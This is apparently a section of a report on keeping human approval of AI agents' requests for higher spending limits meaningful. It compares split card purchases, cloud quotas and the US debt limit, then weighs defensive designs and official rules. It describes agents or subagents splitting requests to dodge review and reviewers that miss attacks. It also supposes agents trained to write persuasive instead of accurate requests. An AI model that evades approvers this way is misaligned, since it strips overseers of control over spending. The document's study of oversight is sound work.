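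Auditors can also find splits without a tip by searching card records. Auditors at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) searched 6.5 million transactions for the VA Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024). They looked for days on which one cardholder had used the same card several times and spent more than $10,000 in total. They found 12,144 possible splits, containing more than 47,000 transactions worth over $188 million. These made up 0.7% of the year's transactions and 3.4% of the money spent.

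The auditors didn't check whether these were real splits. Their rule, as they describe it, could catch two unrelated orders made on the same day, and it would miss a purchase spread over two days or two colleagues' cards. FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, reported about 226,000 possible splits worth more than $560 million at the same department in 2019. The auditors may have counted differently in the two years, so the figures don't show that splitting fell by 95%. But the VA Office of Inspector General did identify 178 actual split purchases, worth $425,000, at one health care system.

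Approvers can miss split purchases that are obvious in the records. In a case that FEDweek describes, a cardholder bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900 and, 22 minutes later, bought another 16 from the same seller at the same price. The auditors blamed approving officials for not monitoring cardholders adequately. Approvers miss other violations too. In 2012, the DoD Office of Inspector General, which audits the US military, used data mining to identify 17 Army card transactions that broke the rules, one of which the Army had detected.

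The number of transactions may be one reason. VA policy allows an approving official to oversee at most 25 card accounts, or 40 if the accounts are for prosthetics. In the year the auditors searched, 14 prosthetics officials were over their limit. Together they were responsible for about 326,400 transactions, or more than 90 per official per working day.

People also split purchases by mistake, and the purchases may be useful. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Potential Misuse of Purchase Cards* (2017) found 18 split purchases of restroom supplies, worth about $73,000, made after a contract expired. The hospitals presumably needed the supplies. The review also found that the cardholders didn't clearly understand the rule and that approving officials didn't question the same routine purchases year after year. *Government Purchase Cards*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit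 agency, found little evidence of potential fraud in small purchases across the government, though the paperwork was often incomplete.

An operator can run the same kind of search on agents' requests. If software adds up the requests for each job and flags any total above $625, it stops the research agent's earlier series of shrinking requests at the third one, when the total reaches $700. The search should cover the whole job, because a one-day search would miss requests spread over several days. It should also count subagents together with the agent that started them, or they could split a request among themselves as colleagues can split a purchase.

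Auditors usually search card records months after the purchases. Agents can file requests within seconds of each other, so an operator would need to search the requests before each approval. Flagged requests belong together, but the agent may not have been trying to avoid scrutiny.

Some cardholders break the rules even though they risk punishment. The Municipality of Anchorage Office of Internal Audit's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (April 2026) reported several transactions that city employees had split to get around their limits. Rules alone will probably restrain AI agents even less, unless training makes them follow the rules.

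### Quota increases in cloud computing

Cloud providers set quotas, which cap how many servers, network addresses or other resources a customer's account can use. Amazon Web Services (AWS) approves smaller increases automatically and sends larger ones to its support staff. According to AWS, the staff may approve, refuse or partly grant a request, and an increase can take a couple of days to take effect.

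The customer's side of the process can also be automatic. AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management* describes software that watches a customer's usage and requests an increase once usage passes 80% of the quota. Amazon's software then decides, so a quota can rise without anyone writing or reading the request. This works for only some quotas, and Amazon's software may apply stricter criteria than its support staff do. If the software refuses, AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions* advises the customer to file a request by hand, which a person may then approve, perhaps with more information about the customer's needs than the software had.

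A faulty program that keeps starting servers would trigger the automatic request at 80% usage, just as a growing business would. Amazon's criteria may distinguish the two, but the usage figure alone doesn't. An operator that raised agents' limits whenever usage was high would also raise the limit of an agent stuck in a loop.

Customers can also request an increase from a program, so an AI agent with the right permissions could file one itself. A sample record in AWS's *How can I request, view, and manage service quota increase requests* includes the requested quota, the status of the request and who made it, but not the reason for it. Amazon keeps the history of these requests for 90 days, so a customer who wants to see how far a quota has risen over a year has to keep separate records.

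It is less clear whether AWS later lowers quotas it has raised. AWS warns that new or little-used accounts may have quotas below the standard level, so usage plays some part, but it describes no routine for lowering a raised quota. It also doesn't appear to publish how many requests it approves, so this case gives evidence about its procedures but not about the quality of its decisions.

Amazon's interests as an approver also differ from those of a company that raises its own agent's limit. Amazon earns more when a customer uses more, while the company pays the bill. A quota limits the quantity of a resource rather than the money a customer spends. An unused quota typically costs nothing, so leaving one high does Amazon's customers little harm until a faulty or hijacked program starts using it. An operator that lets quotas rise automatically still needs a separate limit on spending.

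### The US debt limit

A limit can keep rising even when the increases are widely noticed. US law limits how much the federal government may borrow, and raising this debt limit takes an act of Congress, often after weeks of public argument. The debt limit was $293 billion in mid-1960. In July 2025, Congress raised it by $5 trillion to $41.1 trillion, about 140 times the 1960 figure. The research agent's limit grew by about the same multiple in a year of 10% weekly increases, while the debt limit took 65 years, growing by an average of about 8% a year.

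Inflation and economic growth explain much of the rise, but not all of it. The limit rose from a little over half of annual economic output in 1960 to about a third more than annual output in 2025.

Congress keeps raising the debt limit mainly because refusing would do more damage than raising it. Congress decides on taxes and spending separately from the limit, so when the government reaches the limit, it already has bills to pay under existing laws and could default on them if it can't borrow more. An approver can usually refuse an AI agent more freely, because a hard stop prevents most of the spending before it happens and a refusal puts only the unfinished work at risk.

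Public attention to the federal debt limit has had some effect. In 2011 and 2023, members of Congress who opposed an increase let the government borrow more in return for restrictions on future spending. An approver could likewise approve enough to finish the current job on the condition that the next one starts with a smaller budget. Congress has also lowered the limit, from $300 billion to $275 billion in 1946, after the Second World War.

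Making increases to the US debt limit temporary didn't stop it from rising. From 1971, the permanent limit stayed at $400 billion while Congress passed one temporary increase after another. In 1983, Congress replaced the permanent and temporary limits with a single permanent limit of about $1.4 trillion. An agent's temporary increase can become permanent in the same way if the approver renews it whenever it is about to expire.

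## Designs and rules meant to keep approval meaningful

If the research agent requests a 10% increase every week and nobody refuses, its limit of 1,000 dollars a week reaches about 142,000 dollars a week after a year. A hard test of any remedy is whether it works when the usual approver grants every request unread. Few designs would hold the limit down in that case, and most only help an approver who is willing to read the requests. No published trial appears to have tested any of these designs on requests to raise a limit.

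### Fewer and larger requests

Small requests often aren't worth reading one at a time, so an operator could have the agent ask once a quarter instead of once a week. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews all the actions in it together.

The research agent would request a rise in its weekly limit from 1,000 dollars to 3,452 dollars to cover 13 weeks of 10% weekly growth. If the request is bad and nobody notices all quarter, the company loses about 31,900 dollars. With the odds from the earlier reading example, five minutes of reading would cost 5 dollars and prevent an expected loss of about 255 dollars.

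However, four approvals still take the limit to 142,000 dollars. A quarterly increase also releases money early, so the agent could spend about 18,000 dollars more in those 13 weeks than it could under weekly increases. A single budget of 27,000 dollars for the quarter would prevent the extra spending, but an agent stuck in a loop could spend it all in days.

This remedy is only a proposal. Claude Code users refuse plans far more often than they refuse permission prompts, which fits the idea, but nobody has compared how people judge the same spending in large and small requests.

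### Automatic grants up to a ceiling

Software could instead grant small increases automatically until the limit reaches a ceiling. With a ceiling of 2,000 dollars, it would grant the research agent's first seven requests and send the eighth, to raise the limit from 1,949 dollars to 2,144, to a person. By then the agent could have spent at most about 3,400 dollars more than under its original limit. This would hardly delay sound work, because most requests would no longer wait for a person. The ceiling has to apply to the total limit rather than to the size of each increase, because software that automatically granted any 10% rise would never involve a person.

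The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, includes a working example of a ceiling. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director declares the most the agent may transfer, which is the base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. The case study doesn't report how often the agent reaches the ceiling. Payroll is much easier to forecast than research, so a ceiling for the research agent would need a wider margin or would stop sound work more often.

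### Increases that lapse

Making increases temporary prevents one increase from becoming the baseline for the next. If every increase lapses after a week, a 10% request can only raise the research agent's limit to 1,100 dollars, and the agent can spend at most 57,100 dollars in a year instead of 1.4 million. To reach the limit it would have had after eight permanent increases, its eighth request would have to ask for 114% more than the original limit. An approver who reads nothing would still grant that request, but anyone who glanced at it would see how large it was.

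The burden falls on agents whose workload has permanently grown, because they need 51 approvals a year and stop whenever the approver is late. An operator could instead reset the limit once a quarter. With weekly 10% increases, the limit would then reach $3,138 before each reset, and an agent could spend about $98,000 over the year.

Some products already let permissions lapse, but none has published results. IMDA reports that in CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, approval to edit files lasts for one session. Approval to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command, so the riskier permission lasts longer. CodeBuddy partly makes up for this by asking again when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has already allowed similar commands. An operator could likewise require a new approval when an agent with a standing increase starts spending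 on something different.

### A bound that ordinary approvers can't raise

If the software refuses any limit above 3,000 dollars, whatever the approver decides, the limit stops rising in week 12 at 2,853 dollars, because the next request is for 3,138. The agent can then spend at most about 135,500 dollars in the year, less than a tenth of what it could spend without the bound. Unlike a lapse, the bound still works if the agent makes larger requests.

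Software can enforce such a bound on agents, apart from the overruns that Ye and Tan measured. A company is less certain to leave the bound in place, because whoever can raise it will face the usual pressure when an important job stops. Users may also find a way around it. For example, Anthropic designed Claude Code's automated reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, but a user can leave automatic mode or run the command personally. A spending bound also has to cover new agents and second accounts.

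IMDA recommends that people not be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves. Under that rule, a manager who may spend 3,000 dollars a week couldn't grant an agent a weekly limit of 3,138 dollars.

A low bound can stop justified work. If each market costs 1,000 dollars a week to cover, an agent with good reason to cover twelve would have to stop at three until someone senior acted. A bound of 20,000 dollars would allow all twelve, but it wouldn't stop the 10% rises until week 32.

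### Showing what the agent has already received

In week 20, the research agent asks to raise its limit from 6,116 dollars to 6,727. If the form shows only those figures, the approver sees a 10% increase. If it also shows the original limit of 1,000 dollars, the approver can see that the new limit would be 573% higher than the original. Including results per dollar gives the approver more information. If the agent used to produce ten reports a week for 1,000 dollars and now produces twelve for 6,116, the cost per report has risen from 100 dollars to about 510.

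When Hossain and colleagues tested how people approve agents' actions, those who saw the history approved fewer bad ones. IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and leaving out long logs, but people in Hossain's experiment did worst with the shortest description. A budget request can be short and still include the original limit, the total granted and what the agent produced.

Displaying these figures delays nobody, but an approver can ignore them. Results per dollar can also mislead. An agent can raise its count of results by splitting one report into two, and an agent halfway through a long software migration may look wasteful, even if its work is sound, because it has nothing finished to count.

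### Changing who decides

People who approved earlier spending may keep approving more to justify it, or because they liked the project from the start. An operator could pass the decision to someone new once the total granted exceeds 500 dollars a week. The research agent crosses that threshold with its fifth request. The evidence for changing approvers comes from other settings, in Staw's experiment with students and his study of banks. The new approver would spend twenty minutes reading, which costs about 20 dollars, and the job may have to wait.

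The operator should choose the new approver, because requesters may seek out a lenient one. Police officers in Utah, for example, learned to wait for lenient judges. Mitchell and colleagues say that whoever approves an agent's output shouldn't benefit from it. A developer who resets the session limit on their own task breaks this rule.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers for a different reason, to keep any one reviewer from handling too many of the agents' code changes. Rotation alone could make a ratchet worse. If a new person decides every week, each sees only one 10% rise and nobody remembers the original $1,000.

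They also recommend a second check when one reviewer approves many changes in a row. Neither idea has been tested in a trial. A flag after twenty approvals would fire in week 20, when the limit would already be 6,727 dollars. It would also often flag careful approvers, because if 98% of requests deserve approval, two thirds of all sets of twenty contain no request that should be refused. Counting increases to the same job works better, because a flag after five would fire in week 5 and few jobs need five increases.

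### Planted requests

An operator can test whether approvers examine requests by planting some that they should refuse, then cancelling any increase they approve. For the research agent, a planted request might be for a 10% increase to keep producing reports that nobody has opened for a month.

Anthropic tested this method on agents' permission prompts as a way to measure people's catch rate. Its use as a remedy is still only a proposal. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of reviewer or retraining.

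Ten planted requests are enough to tell very good approvers from very poor ones. An approver with a catch rate of 89% will almost certainly refuse at least five of them, while one with a catch rate of 13.6% will do so less than 1% of the time. If the operator plants one request a week, though, the research agent's limit will have reached 2,594 dollars before the operator has the result.

Approvers who expect traps may also refuse sound requests more often. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data to judge employees' performance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure. An approver whose bonus depends on catching planted requests has a reason to refuse anything unusual.

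### The designs compared

The table assumes that the agent asks for 10% more every week and that the approver grants everything.

| Design | Effect on the rises | Main cost to sound work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly requests | No stop, but 4 decisions instead of 52 | Needs a longer forecast | Only proposed |
| Automatic grants up to $2,000 | First reach a person in week 8 | Very little below the ceiling | Only proposed; a related ceiling is in use |
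| Increases that lapse after a week | Limit stays at $1,100 unless requests get larger | Renewal every week | Only proposed; some permissions already lapse |
| Bound of $3,000 | Stop in week 12 at $2,853 | Growing work waits for a senior decision | Caps tested on agents; a bound on approvers only proposed |
| History and results on the form | No stop | Long jobs look unproductive | Tested on agents' actions |
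| New approver after $500 in increases | A new person decides in week 5 | About $20 of reading and some delay | Tested elsewhere |
| Rotation and flags for long runs | Flag in week 20, or week 5 if counted by job | Extra checks on careful approvers | Only proposed |
| Planted requests | No stop, but a low catch rate shows after about ten weeks | Reading time and more wrong refusals | Measurement tested on agents; remedy only proposed |

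The designs can also work together. Software could grant increases up to 2,000 dollars, a person who sees the full history could decide between 2,000 and 3,000, and someone senior could decide above that. In the first twelve weeks, people would make five decisions instead of twelve. At twenty minutes each, these would cost about 100 dollars, and an agent that really needed more money would have to wait for a person's decision five times.

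### Whether people should decide routine requests

Granting requests automatically up to a ceiling assumes that people needn't decide every one. Anthropic argues the same about permission prompts, because its automated reviewer caught far more planted dangers than people did. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers depend on. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so neither figure is the reviewer's miss rate in everyday use.

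In an independent test, Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk was not. The reviewer missed considerably more than the 17% Anthropic reported, particularly because it didn't check file edits. A supervisor system for budgets would likewise miss any spending that doesn't pass through it.

Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He doubts that any reviewer could stop an agent from following ordinary-looking setup instructions that install a malicious package. He instead looks for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. The equivalent for spending is a low fixed limit, which limits the company's losses even when every reviewer makes a mistake.

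Wang and colleagues argue that people remain indispensable. One of their reasons was that, as of April 2026, none of the 21 products they surveyed relied on a model to infer whether an action matched the user's intent. This reason is now weaker because Anthropic's reviewer does so by default for many users. Their other main argument is that some decisions depend on facts the user never wrote down, and that even a perfect model can't recover those facts. This applies strongly to budgets. A supervisor system can detect from the log that an agent is in a loop, but it can't determine what a finished report is worth to the company unless someone has provided that information. However, a person can state that value once, as a ceiling, before the job starts.

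Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people who hand over routine work will still be ready for the rare hard case, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator has when it fails. For example, an approver who used to research markets can tell whether 400 dollars is a fair price for a data set, but may lose that ability after a year in which the agent did all the research.

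Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could produce agents that write plans that are easy to skim. Similarly, an agent trained on whether people approve its requests for higher limits could learn to write persuasive requests rather than accurate forecasts. Training it instead on whether jobs finish within the new limit would reduce that risk.

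The evidence for their central claim is indirect. It includes research on older kinds of automation, programmers' accounts of losing concentration, and a study that recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays with AI. None of this measures whether approvers catch a smaller share of problems after months of working with agents. Their reply to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, is that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a plan. They also expect better explanations to help only partly, because explanations can be wrong and take attention to read.

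Mitchell and colleagues reach a different conclusion, but they also want automated checks and clear bounds, so that people spend their attention on decisions that need judgement. The two sides disagree about whether people can judge well if they seldom do it. If they can't, approvers need practice as well as fewer requests. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. An administrator could estimate the cost of a few jobs each month before looking at the actual bill. This would take time, and nobody has shown that it raises the catch rate.

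There is a strong case for deciding small increases under a ceiling automatically, because each mistake does little harm and the ceiling limits the total. The warning about lost skill matters more for the large requests that a person still decides.

### What official texts require

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, which covers only high-risk AI systems, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limitations, override its output, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

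The rule doesn't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk obligations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

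Article 14 doesn't mention resource limits or requests to raise them, and an agent that does market research probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, since warning the students in Skitka's flight simulator about the bias didn't prevent it. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how many bad outputs people catch.

Singapore's framework is voluntary, but its advice on approval is more specific. IMDA suggests requiring a written justification for high-risk approvals and refusing an action by default when no approver can be reached. It also advises organisations to audit their approvers, and warns that those who respond quickly or rarely refuse or change requests may be rubber-stamping.

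Both signs need careful reading, because refusals are also rare when most requests are sound and response times may include time in a queue.

IMDA's framework comes closest to addressing requests for higher limits when it recommends that an agent's authority should normally expire after a set time or session, with "explicit escalation paths for elevated permissions". That passage concerns what an agent may do, and the framework doesn't appear to explain how to decide whether an agent gets a larger budget.

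Singapore's financial regulator published a framework in July 2026 for checking financial AI agents' actions before they take effect. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the framework isn't regulatory guidance.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for measuring approval. Hsu is a former acting head of the US regulator for national banks. Under the proposal, a bank would state how independently each agent works and support the statement with evidence. A bank claiming that a person approves every important action would record how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject the agent's proposals. It would also plant harmless but materially wrong proposals, block them before they take effect, and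 count how many the reviewers catch.

If the records show that people accept proposals by reflex, the bank has to classify the agent as one that works alone and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. The bank could then no longer count the approvals as a control. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which patterns in the records prove careful review, or whether planted tests predict how people handle unusual cases in real work. They also call for labour protections to keep employers from using the results to punish workers.

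The proposal lists budgets for steps, time and spending among an agent's controls, but doesn't appear to discuss requests to raise them. According to the proposal, weakening a control can invalidate earlier evidence about the agent. By that reasoning, a large standing increase could require the bank to retest the agent before relying on the old results.
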